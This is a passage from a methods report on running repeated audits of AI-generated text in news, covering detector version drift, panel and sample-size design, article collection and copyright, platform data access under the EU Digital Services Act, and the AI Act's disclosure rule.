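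Changes in the mix of topics matter less, but they can still distort the trend. Weather articles made up 0.8% of the Maryland collection, and Pangram flagged 27.7% of them. If a bad hurricane season raised weather to 5% of the news, the overall flagged share would climb from 9.1% to 9.9%. To remove this effect, the team calculates the flagged share for each topic and averages those shares using the same topic weights in every wave.

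Visokay and colleagues separated growth in AI text within groups of web sites from changes in each group's share of pages. AI text rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026. Of that, 15.7 points came from growth within the two groups of sites that others link to least, and only 1.4 from those groups' larger share of all pages. Pages of 300 words or more also grew from 49% to 54% of the total since 2019. Detectors work better on long texts, so that alone would have raised the flagged share. A news audit should hold article length constant too.

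An ongoing audit should also keep counting only new articles. The faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found is among all pages, old and new. Among newly published English-language articles, Graphite, a firm they cite, found that the AI share was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be right, because the AI share of all pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

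### New models and changing human prose

Developers train AI-text detectors on output from the language models available at the time. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how the arrival of new models affects detection. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors on the rewrites and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

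A detector trained on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the next model's rewrites in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, it caught only 27% (GPT-5) and 4% (Meta's Muse-Glimmer). Accuracy can therefore drop suddenly with a new release, and a test from three months ago may already be out of date. Pangram 3.3.2's accuracy also varied by model. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

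Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, observed such a lapse as it happened. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts they had the model write, but it did much better after an update in May. Pangram Labs reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their prompts may explain the gap.

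A news audit that spring could have recorded a fall in AI use that never happened. Suppose the share of articles containing AI text stays at 10%. If the detector catches 95% of the text written by older models, it flags 9.5% of all articles. If 30% of the AI articles then come from a newer model whose text it catches only 34% of the time, it flags 7.7%.

Auditors can check the detector before the wave by having each widely used new model write and rewrite a few hundred news articles, then measuring how many the detector catches. Nakajima and Mizuno also offer an early warning that needs no detector. They compared word frequencies in different models' rewrites and found that the more two models differed, the worse detection carried over from one to the other. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had changed most in vocabulary from their predecessors.

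Human prose also changes over time, which causes the opposite error. To test this, Ren and colleagues fitted the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues to scientific abstracts from 2010, then applied it to abstracts from 2020, when the true AI share was about zero. The method attributed 15.1% of the 2020 sentences to AI, compared with 2.3% for 2010, because scientists' prose had changed in ten years. Reporters who read chatbot text every day may change their prose faster.

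Testing the detector on old articles can't reveal this problem, because their writers had never seen a chatbot's prose. The test requires recent writing that is certainly human, and Ren and colleagues know of no way to get it except to pay for it. An audit could commission 300 short news stories a year from reporters working under supervision. If the detector flagged none, its false positive rate on current human prose would probably be below 1%. The test is imperfect because supervised, paid writing differs somewhat from ordinary reporting.

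Comparing methods is an easier way to look for changes in human writing. If chatbot words become more common but the share of text flagged by a good detector stays level, people have probably started using those words themselves. Ren and colleagues trained simple detectors on 2020 abstracts and applied them to later ones. These detectors estimated more than three times as much growth in AI use as a method that adapts to current text did. Pangram's estimate was close to the lower figure, so changes in human prose have probably not distorted it much so far.

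### Changing the detector without breaking the series

An audit team whose detector is weakening can keep the old version or update it, but either choice alone gives a false trend. In an invented example, the true share of AI articles rises from 10% to 12% between two waves. The old version catches 80% of AI articles in the first wave and 60% in the second, the new version catches 95% in both, and neither makes false positives. Keeping the old version would show a fall from 8% to 7.2%, while updating it for the second wave would show a rise from 8% to 11.4%.

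| Method | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version on both waves | 8.0% | 7.2% | −0.8 points |
| Old version on wave 1, new on wave 2 | 8.0% | 11.4% | +3.4 points |
| New version on both waves | 9.5% | 11.4% | +1.9 points |

Freezing the version keeps the method constant while its accuracy decays, and here it turns a rise into a fall. Updating restores the accuracy but makes the rise look much too steep. The remedy takes some preparation:

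1. Save the full text of every article on the day of collection.
2. When a new version appears, score the latest wave with both versions.
3. Rescore a random sample of each earlier wave with the new version.
4. Run both versions on a standing test set of known human articles and known AI articles, including AI articles from the models in use at the time of each wave.
5. Publish the old and new series side by side, and correct each wave with the sensitivity measured for its own period.

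The test set is necessary because a new version of a detector can be worse on old text. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If the new version in the example caught only 80% of the first wave's AI articles, rescoring would give 8.0% and 11.4%, the same false jump as without rescoring.

The sample for rescoring can be fairly small. If two versions disagree on 3% of articles, a random sample of 3,000 articles is enough to estimate the net difference between the versions to within about 0.6 percentage points.

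Auditors can score the latest wave with both versions only while the old one still runs. Pangram runs on its maker's computers, so auditors can't keep a copy. *Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide* (Spero, 2026) advised researchers who need an unchanging version for reproducibility not to move to 3.0, but it also gave 1 April 2026 as the closing date for 2.0. The guide, *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) and the release notes (Pangram, 2026) show how quickly the versions followed one another.

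| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | 3.0 | A new "AI-assisted" category, and text windows that no longer overlap |
| Late January 2026 | 3.1 | Replaced 3.0 automatically for users of the programming interface |
| 27 February 2026 | 3.2 | Caught more AI text |
| 13 May 2026 | 3.3 | Caught more text from the newest models, with slightly more false flags on human text put through Google Translate |
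| 15 May 2026 | 3.3.1 | Split documents of over 450 words differently |
| 18 May 2026 | 3.3.2 | A bug fix that changed under 3% of predictions |

### The Maryland team's update

Russell and colleagues used version 2.0 for every result in their paper. The example articles they link to show scores from version 3.2, and they report that the labels were consistent. Those examples are few and hand-picked, so their agreement does not replace rescoring a random sample.

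The team's public dashboard, AI News Audit (2025), went live on 18 October 2025. By 19 June 2026 its changelog listed one update, dated 12 June. The team had added articles published up to that day, moved to Pangram 3.3 and rescored both its news and its opinion collections. Rescoring them was the right method, and by then the only one, because Pangram 2.0 was no longer available. The team had promised to add new articles and run new disclosure checks, but the changelog lists no new checks.

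The changelog also doesn't compare the 2.0 and 3.3 scores for the same articles, so readers can't tell how much of any difference from the published 9.1% comes from the software. For example, if the true prevalence in 2025 was 11.3% and the false positive rate was 0.1%, a version that caught 80% of AI articles would flag 9.1% of all articles, and one that caught 97% would flag about 11%. The better software alone would then produce nearly the whole rise from 9% to 11%.

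The categories also changed. The paper's "mixed" group included uncertain articles, whereas version 3 sorts text by how much AI assistance it shows. Pangram Labs admits that the boundaries are "more of an art than a science", according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. The Maryland team also replaced the language model that assigns topics and relabelled the old articles with the new one. The team's changelog dates the rescoring to May and gives the version only as 3.3, but three builds of 3.3 came out within six days that month.

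Pangram Labs retired version 3 on 30 September 2026, so the next update will need Pangram 4 and another rescoring. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* gives the new price as $0.05 per 100 words, two to ten times the old one. At about 600 words an article, rescoring all 186,507 articles from 2025 would cost roughly $56,000, and rescoring a random sample of 3,000 would cost about $900.

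An audit can guard against updates to a commercial detector by also running one that it can store. Pangram has released two small detectors for non-commercial use that run on a laptop, but they are weaker than its commercial one. On one of the company's own tests, the better of the two missed 6.2% of AI texts, while the commercial version 3.2 missed 0.7%. When Visokay and colleagues set that same small detector to flag 1% of human test texts, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. Its accuracy will also fall over time, but nobody can change the stored copy remotely. If the share of articles flagged by the commercial detector jumps on the day of an update and the share flagged by the stored one doesn't, the update is the likely cause.

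Switching to another company's detector would be worse still. Pangram 4.1 flagged 18.8% of the 1,000 news articles from November 2026. The agreement rates in Desai and colleagues imply that Gemini 4 Carbon would have flagged about 15.1% of them and Claude Fable 5.2 about 19.4%. Estimates for the web differ even more. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported for the Pew Research Center that one in ten of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. Both took pages from the same public archive, but Pew reported what its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for errors. Combining the two figures in one series would make AI text appear to triple in a month.

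### Fixed, fresh and rotating panels

A fixed panel, with the same outlets in every wave, is the best way to see whether those outlets have changed, because lasting differences between them cancel out. But it becomes less useful over time. The panel shrinks as outlets close, new sites can't be added, and outlets that know they are on it may behave differently or move their AI text elsewhere. It suits a study of named papers or chains over a year or two.

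A new random sample in each wave shows the press as it is at the time, including new titles if the team updates its list. But each sample contains different papers, so a few heavy AI users in one sample can look like a trend. New samples suit snapshots taken years apart, when few of the original outlets would be left to track.

A rotating panel replaces part of the sample in each wave. For example, 600 outlets could be split into six groups of 100, with one group leaving after every wave and a new random group joining. Consecutive waves would share 500 outlets, and with quarterly waves each outlet would stay for 18 months. The team can also compare the newest group with the longest-serving one in the same wave. If they differ by more than chance would explain, either the older group no longer represents the wider press or being audited has changed its behavior. An ongoing national audit should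 use this design. To follow the largest chains closely, the team can add a small fixed panel and report its results separately.

### How many articles a wave needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise from 9% to 11%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change if it is real (called 80% power). For two independent samples, the number of articles per wave is

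n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.09 and p₂ = 0.11, n = 7.84 × 0.1798 / 0.0004, or about 3,500 articles if the articles are independent. If ρ, the similarity of articles from the same outlet, is 0.1, the design effect at ten articles per outlet is 1.9, and the team needs about 6,700 articles. At the Maryland average of 122 articles per outlet, the design effect is 13.1, and the team needs about 46,000.

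The Maryland data suggest that ρ is closer to 0.3, which roughly doubles or triples these numbers. Keeping the same outlets brings them down again. For a change between two waves with m articles per outlet, the design effect becomes

(1 − ρ) + mρ(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between an outlet's AI rate in one wave and the next, multiplied by the share of outlets that stay in the sample. Nobody has published that correlation for newspapers. The table assumes 0.8.

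| Design | Articles per wave if ρ = 0.1 | Articles per wave if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample, 122 per outlet | 46,000 | 131,000 |
| Fresh sample, 10 per outlet | 6,700 | 13,000 |
| Rotating panel, 10 per outlet | 4,300 | 6,000 |
| Fixed panel, 10 per outlet | 3,900 | 4,600 |

The rotating panel of 600 outlets, with ten articles from each, is therefore about the right size even at the higher ρ. It could not reliably detect a rise of one point, which would take about four times as many articles. These numbers allow only for sampling error, and a larger sample would not correct for a change in the detector.

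### Edits, deletions and dates

After publication, an outlet may remove an invented quotation, add a disclosure note or delete the story. The team should save the text and the full page when it first finds an article, score that version, and revisit the page after 30 days and at the next wave. It should code a disclosure added after publication as late, because the first readers never saw it.

Saving articles when they are published also prevents a false trend. If outlets delete AI articles once somebody exposes them, a team that collects last year's articles today will find too few AI articles, and AI use will seem to have risen since. The Maryland study of ten reporters could have this problem because it relied on older articles still online. The main collection is safer because the software downloaded articles about twice a week. However, Russell and colleagues release links, not texts,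 so outsiders who rescore the articles later will have only what is still at those addresses.

Quarterly waves make sense because AI text on the web has lately grown by 8.1 points a year, or about two points a quarter, which the planning example can detect. If news is growing at a similar pace, each monthly wave would need about eight times as many articles to detect a change of 0.7 points. The main comparison should be with the same quarter a year earlier, because seasonal topics such as school sport and summer weather change the mix of stories. The team has to renew its test set for every wave, since the 23 models in Nakajima and Mizuno's study came out at a rate of about one every seven weeks, from only three companies.

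The team should publish its plan in a public registry that date-stamps it before the first wave. The plan should fix the collection dates, the definition of AI use, the detector and its settings, and the one comparison that will count as the main result. Choosing one comparison matters because a team that tests 20 chains for a rise at the 5% level will find an average of one even if nothing has changed. The plan also needs a rule for replacing the detector, since its maker may withdraw it mid-year. While the names of outlets in the random groups are still secret, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code computed from the names. The team can recompute the code later to prove that it didn't alter the list.

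### Who keeps a tracker going

Other trackers also struggle to stay current. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) followed open-access medical articles and flagged 11.2% of them in March 2025, a year before the study appeared. News auditors could use a baseline like the study's. Before AI tools became popular, its detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of manuscripts a month, so an early rise of a point or two would have been weak evidence of AI use. The detector also flagged only 40% of papers whose authors disclosed using a language model, though some of those authors may have used it very lightly. News auditors can run the same test on articles that carry an AI notice.

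The web tracker by Visokay and colleagues came out of a 2026 summer school, where all 13 of them were organisers or participants. Their series goes back to 2019 because the non-profit Common Crawl had already saved pages from those years. Because those pages are still available, a later team can extend the series or recompute all of it with a better detector. A news audit has no equivalent archive to rely on, so it has to build its own from the first day.

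NewsGuard funds its tracker of content farms by selling it as a live data feed, though it and its partner Pangram Labs both gain if the list grows. The Maryland audit was supported by two National Science Foundation awards and one from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its first update took almost eight months to come out.

Software is a small part of the cost. At Pangram 4's list price, scoring four waves of 6,000 articles would cost about $7,200 a year, and rescoring old articles would add $900 for every 3,000. Most of the money has to go to people who repair broken feeds, find out why newspapers have vanished, renew the test set and check pages for disclosures. A funder that wants to measure a trend should pay a maintainer for several years and settle at the start who will take over the saved texts and old scores if the project ends.

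## Getting access to articles and platform data

An ongoing audit needs the text of published articles. To estimate how much AI-written news people see, it also needs data on how those articles spread through search engines and social media. Most articles are on the open web, although publishers increasingly block the software that collects them. Companies such as Google and Meta own the data on how articles spread, and they share little of it unless a law requires them to.

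### Four ways to collect articles

**RSS feeds** are the cheapest source, and the Maryland team used them for most of its news collection. A feed lists only a site's latest stories, often with just a headline and a summary, so the software still has to fetch each page. This method misses sites without feeds, which can remove whole chains from a sample.

**Crawling** uses software to visit a site's pages and follow the links. A crawler can reach sites that have no feed, but it misses pages that nothing links to and needs repair whenever a site changes its layout. Many sites also publish a sitemap, a list of pages meant for search engines. News sitemaps usually list only the last two days' stories, so a team that relies on them has to check them at least every other day.

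**Licensed archives** hold articles that publishers have agreed to supply. The Maryland team took its opinion articles from one such archive, ProQuest. These archives go back years and include articles behind paywalls, but they cover few small weeklies and may omit online-only stories. They also tend to store plain text without the surrounding web page, so coders can't check for a disclosure notice. Before using an archive, a team has to find out whether the licence allows bulk downloads and sending the text to an outside detector.

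**Web archives** such as the Wayback Machine save copies of pages. They are the only way to recover many deleted or altered articles, but they visit small sites irregularly and may have no copy from the week an auditor needs. Russell and colleagues could not measure AI use in *Dear Annie*, the advice column with AI-written replies, because it runs on so many sites that its past columns were hard to collect.

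A team can check its main method by running a second one on a few papers. Suppose that in one week a paper's feed yields 180 stories and a crawl finds 240, with 170 in both. Together they found 250, so the feed missed 70, or 28%. The feed understates AI use if those 70 are mostly automated weather pages, and probably overstates it if they are mostly obituaries.

### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

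Software often gets only the opening paragraph of a paywalled article, which is too short for a detector to judge. The team can buy a subscription, use a licensed archive or code the article "cannot tell". Leaving paywalled papers out without saying so could mislead readers, because the national estimate of AI use would be too high if, as seems likely, paywalls are more common at large papers, which use less AI.

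Publishers also restrict crawlers, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Crawlers can ignore this file, but publishers increasingly add technical blocks as well. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. Publishers aim these measures at companies that collect text to train AI models, but blocks on unfamiliar software can also stop auditors.

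Publishers have also begun to restrict the Internet Archive, the non-profit that runs the Wayback Machine. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* were among them, because they feared that AI companies would take articles from the archived copies. Auditors can lose both old articles and independent evidence of what was published. If a newspaper denies running a story, a copy held by a neutral third party is better evidence than one held by its accuser. An auditor can partly make up for the loss by registering a hash of each saved page on the day of collection, to prove later that nobody has altered the file.

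A crawler should identify itself, give a contact address and request pages slowly. If a site blocks it, it is better to record the block, ask the publisher for permission, and report how many publishers refused than to disguise the crawler as an ordinary reader. A disguise would get more articles, but it would give outlets an easy reason to complain about the audit.

### Copyright and the release of texts

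To run a detector, a team has to copy whole articles, and the law on this differs between the EU and the United States.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and publishers can't remove that right by contract. The organisations may also keep the copies securely so that others can verify the results. Article 4 covers everybody else, but publishers can opt out of it. A university in the EU can therefore analyse articles from a publisher that has opted out, while a newspaper or campaign group running the same audit may not be able to.

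The United States has no such exception, so researchers rely on fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much is copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In the Google Books case, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that scanning entire books to build a search tool was fair use. An audit that copies articles to produce a label and a percentage can make a similar argument. That argument doesn't cover bypassing a paywall, which a separate law on technical locks may forbid, or breaching a site's terms of use. In 2022, an appeals court found that the data company hiQ probably didn't violate the federal anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but hiQ later lost for breaching the LinkedIn terms it had accepted.

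Publishing the collected texts would be much harder to defend, since anyone could read the articles without visiting the newspapers' websites. Russell and colleagues released only links and metadata, citing the rights of content owners. A middle course is to publish the links, labels and hashes, and to deposit the texts with a university library that lets other researchers test them on the library's computers. Outsiders could then recheck articles that have since changed or disappeared.

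### Why exposure matters

A collection of articles can show how much AI-written news outlets publish, but auditors need exposure data to know how much of it people were shown. Suppose a sample has 100 AI-written articles and 900 human-written ones. If platforms show each AI article 1,000 times and each human one 10,000 times, AI articles make up 10% of the sample but 1.1% of the views. If each AI article gets 20,000 views instead, their share of views is 18%.

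Content farms rely particularly on platforms because they have few loyal readers. According to French figures from GESTE, more than three-quarters of visits to AI-generated sites came through Google. Data on how often Google displayed each site, and to how many people, would show far more about the sites' influence than a count of their articles.

Researchers used to get some platform data for free. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. CrowdTangle showed researchers and journalists which public Facebook and Instagram posts were drawing the most reactions, and let them search for a news site's address to find who was sharing it.

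The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, covers public posts and adds view counts. Academic and non-profit researchers have to apply for access and do most of their analysis inside a controlled system. Most newsrooms don't qualify. YouTube gives approved academics a larger allowance of public data, such as titles and view counts. TikTok's research interface supplies public videos, comments and account details, but *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes it as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". The access that researchers received at X was equivalent to a paid tier costing at least $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). None of these tools shows what an individual user's feed contained.

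### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to services that reach about 45 million people a month in the EU, a tenth of the population, once the European Commission designates them. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, along with Reddit and Roblox (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*).

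Article 40 requires these services to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to civic discourse and elections. Researchers can request the data through two routes.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Anything visible on the service, such as posts and view counts | Records that outsiders can't see, such as what each user was shown |
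| In force since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| Must the researcher be in the EU? | No | No |

Applicants on either route must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only the data their research needs. Those seeking internal data must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. A team that includes employees of a detector company, as the Maryland team did, could struggle to show its independence.

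The detailed rules on internal data are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). It borrows its definition of a research organisation from the copyright directive, so an auditor who falls outside Article 3 of one law will generally be ineligible for internal data under the other. An application goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base or to the regulator at home, which gives an opinion. Most large platforms are based in Ireland.
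2. The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide, and can extend that if it gives reasons.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the data, the date and the form of access, and publishes a summary.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would create serious risks to security or confidential information. The regulator has another 15 days to reply.
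5. A platform that still objects can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator need not take part.
6. The platform provides the data, with documentation, either by transfer or in a secure system where researchers work without taking copies away.

If every step, including mediation, took the maximum time, a researcher would wait nearly eight months, even without an extension. By then, an audit with quarterly waves would have run two more. A sensible first application would therefore cover several past and future waves.

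It should also ask for totals instead of personal records. An auditor could submit a list of 500 news sites and request the number of times the platform showed links to each one, by month and country. The platform would not need to hand over anyone's history, which removes much of the data protection work. The regulation lists individual exposure histories among the data that researchers can request, and *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) also gives exposure logs as an example of non-public data. An audit needs these histories only for questions about who sees AI text, such as whether older readers see more of it.

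The research has to concern risks in the EU. A study of content farms that reach French readers would plausibly qualify, but a study of AI use in Alabama weeklies would not. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission accepts material from outside the EU if it strengthens the European findings, so a team could include American sites as a comparison.

Article 40 doesn't give researchers access to newsrooms' data. It applies only to designated platforms and search engines (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025)), and a newspaper's site is mostly not a platform, because it publishes its own articles instead of hosting other people's. A researcher can use the law to ask Google how often it displayed a story, but not to ask the newspaper who wrote it.

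### What applicants have received

On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including reshares and reported posts. Their team had two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, and two of the three had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 would work. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven requirements.

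One application failed partly over proof of employment. The researchers could not show that they worked at their universities because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision. The regulator also wanted more information about their independence, data security, choice of data and dates, and publication plans. The researchers had treated the application like a bid for research funding. They now advise others to prepare it as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

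Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, and AI features were among the subjects (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that nobody had yet obtained data. In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that there were still no approvals, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She also said that the catalogues in which platforms must list their data are superficial, which leaves applicants guessing what to ask for. An audit planned for 2027 should not depend on platforms' internal data.

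The public route has produced more, but results vary by platform. In a tracker based on researchers' own reports, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters (Bruns). Even approved researchers lack adequate access if the data they receive are incomplete. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

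X is the only company the Commission has fined under the Act. The €120 million fine, issued in December 2025, included €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling examined the decision after Republicans in the US Congress published it. For five months after the public-data rule took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. X told the Commission that three part-time employees handled the requests.

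The Commission's reasoning about X also matters for other platforms. It concluded that platforms can't charge for this access, reject researchers for having no institution or living outside the EU, or use their terms of service to ban qualified researchers from scraping (collecting data from the pages with software). Researchers don't need advance permission to scrape, but they must meet the data security conditions, and a platform may block their software until they show that they qualify.

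These conclusions may not last. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), but X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Peers adds that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform themselves for breaking the Act. Until they do, researchers who are turned away by a platform depend largely on the Commission to act.

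### Data donation and access outside the EU

Users can supply some of the missing data. EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Google, for example, lets account holders download their YouTube viewing history and, if they sync it, their Chrome browsing history. In a data donation study, volunteers request these files and pass part of them to researchers.

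For a news audit, each volunteer could open the file in a program on their own computer. The program would pick out visits to news sites, show them to the volunteer, and send only what the volunteer agreed to share. The team would then fetch those articles and run the detector on them. If 800 volunteers each shared 50 visits and the detector flagged AI text in 2,400 of the 40,000 articles, the flagged share of their news reading would be 6%. This method measures reading directly and needs no cooperation from a platform beyond the download.

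Volunteers are unlikely to be typical, though. People who distrust technology companies, or visit sites they would rather not reveal, may refuse. Browsing histories also omit headlines that people scrolled past without opening, and many people read news inside apps that the histories don't cover. The team should base the margin of error on the number of volunteers, not visits, because each person's reading is concentrated on a few sites. Weller treats donations as a supplement to platform data, to be combined with scraping and official interfaces.

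Researchers outside the EU can use Article 40 if their work concerns risks in the EU, but they usually have less access to data in their own countries. The United States has no equivalent law, so American researchers depend on what companies choose to offer. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026, after a year's work, that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, who led the writing of its report, argues that without access nobody independent can tell whether the platforms' new protections for teenagers work. Independent researchers would also need access to check whether a platform had kept a promise to show people less AI-generated news.

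### How EU election observers work with uneven data

Election observers faced this problem earlier. In *Social Media Monitoring During Elections*, Goldzweig, Lupion and Meyer-Resende (2019) surveyed eight major observer organisations and found that only a few had taken concrete steps to monitor social media. EU missions now follow Election Observation and Democracy Support's *EU EOM Guidelines for Observing Online Election-Related Content* (2025), which are written on the assumption that platforms will differ in what they reveal.

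Observers measure influence differently on each platform, depending on what data it makes available. They may use shares or interactions on Facebook, reach or impressions on X, and views on YouTube. An auditor tracking AI-written articles should do the same and avoid adding the figures together, because a person can see a post many times without interacting with it.

The guidelines also advise missions against monitoring online advertising by hand in countries where Meta hasn't fully introduced its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, because a short mission can't do it well. The mission can instead report the platform's lack of transparency as a finding and recommend changes. A news audit could likewise publish what it asked each platform for, what it received and when.

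Missions compare their results with those of local groups, other international monitors and election authorities, partly because they are in the country only briefly. They lack the capacity to monitor foreign manipulation campaigns directly, so they exchange information with EU bodies that specialise in them. An audit team could similarly rely on investigators such as Jean-Marc Manach for lists of content farms, as long as it credits them and checks a sample.

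### What newsrooms could share

Newsrooms have the evidence that would settle most of an audit's uncertain cases. Russell and colleagues propose that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use, and that outside contributors submit a statement about their own use with each article. They intend these records to improve disclosure to readers, but the records would also help auditors.

A useful log needs to record only the article's address, the tool, what the tool did (checking spelling, translating, rewriting or drafting) and who reviewed the result. If an outlet shared logs for 300 articles that a model had substantially rewritten, and the detector flagged 240, the detector would have caught 80% of that newsroom's AI text, a figure that laboratory tests can only approximate. The team could also use articles logged as spelling checks to measure how often the detector flags help that the audit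 doesn't count.

Logs also contain errors. Reporters who break the rules are the least likely to record it, and contributors can sign false statements. Auditors should compare the logs with detector results and ask about any disagreements, without assuming either is correct.

Few outlets are likely to volunteer their logs. Russell and colleagues cite research showing that readers find news less credible when they learn a machine wrote it, so an outlet that shares its logs risks looking worse than a competitor that uses more AI but doesn't disclose it. Logs could also be used against an outlet in a libel case, or reveal confidential sources if they include the text that reporters typed into a chatbot. Reporters and their unions may see them as a way to monitor staff. Lawsuits give some publishers another reason for caution. Advance, which automates its weather reports, is suing the AI company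 Cohere over the use of its journalism, and its lawyers may not welcome a detailed record of Advance's own AI use.

An arrangement modelled on Article 40's secure systems would remove some of these objections. A university could hold the logs without the text of prompts, let researchers run comparisons without copying anything, and publish only results that combine at least ten outlets. This would protect newspapers from being singled out, but they would still get little in return for the work. The most promising candidates are outlets that already disclose their AI use, and their logs would be least useful for studying the outlets that don't.

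## Turning audit findings into evidence for policy

The people who might act on an audit need different things from it. A legislator deciding whether to require AI labels needs a national estimate of undisclosed AI use, which a few wrongly flagged articles hardly change. An advertiser needs a list of sites to avoid, and each honest site listed by mistake loses income.

| User | Decision | Most useful finding | Main limit |
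|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Whether to pass a labelling law, and whom it should cover | National prevalence with its range, the trend, and differences by size of outlet | Says nothing about why outlets stay silent |
| Regulators | Which outlets to question | Differences by owner, and unlabelled articles on public matters | Can't show whether an editor checked an article |
| Press councils | Whether one article broke the code | A named case with evidence beyond a detector's score | Gives no rate |
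| Platforms | Which sites to demote or stop paying | Networks of sites with one operator, and how many people see them | Misses sites that stand alone |
| Advertisers | Where not to place advertisements | A current list of content farms | Goes out of date within weeks |
| Newsrooms | Whether staff and contributors follow the rules | The outlet's own flagged articles, sent privately | Editors still have to ask the writer |

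Legislators often exempt businesses below a certain size from regulations. In the University of Maryland data, an exemption for papers with a circulation below 100,000 would cover 750 of the 774 papers whose circulation is known, including most of the heaviest users of AI. Yet the median small paper had AI text in only 2.9% of its articles. An exemption for papers that rarely publish AI text would fit these figures better, but would be harder for officials to check.

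A repeated audit can also test whether a labelling law increases disclosure. In the Maryland check, 7 of the 200 flagged articles (3.5%) carried a notice. To detect a rise to 10% with 80% power, a team needs about 230 flagged articles in each wave, one per newspaper, which is slightly more than the Maryland team checked by hand.

### The European rule on AI-written text

The EU's AI Act gives auditors their clearest legal benchmark. Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and national market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to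 comply (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Fines can reach 3% of turnover (PPC Land, *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*).

An outlet doesn't have to label AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission (2026) explained both conditions in July, in guidelines that don't bind the courts.

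Review requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance and check the facts. A spelling check, approval without real engagement, review by another AI system, or merely having an editorial policy isn't enough. The exemption also lapses if a model makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, for instance by shortening an approved story for the website.

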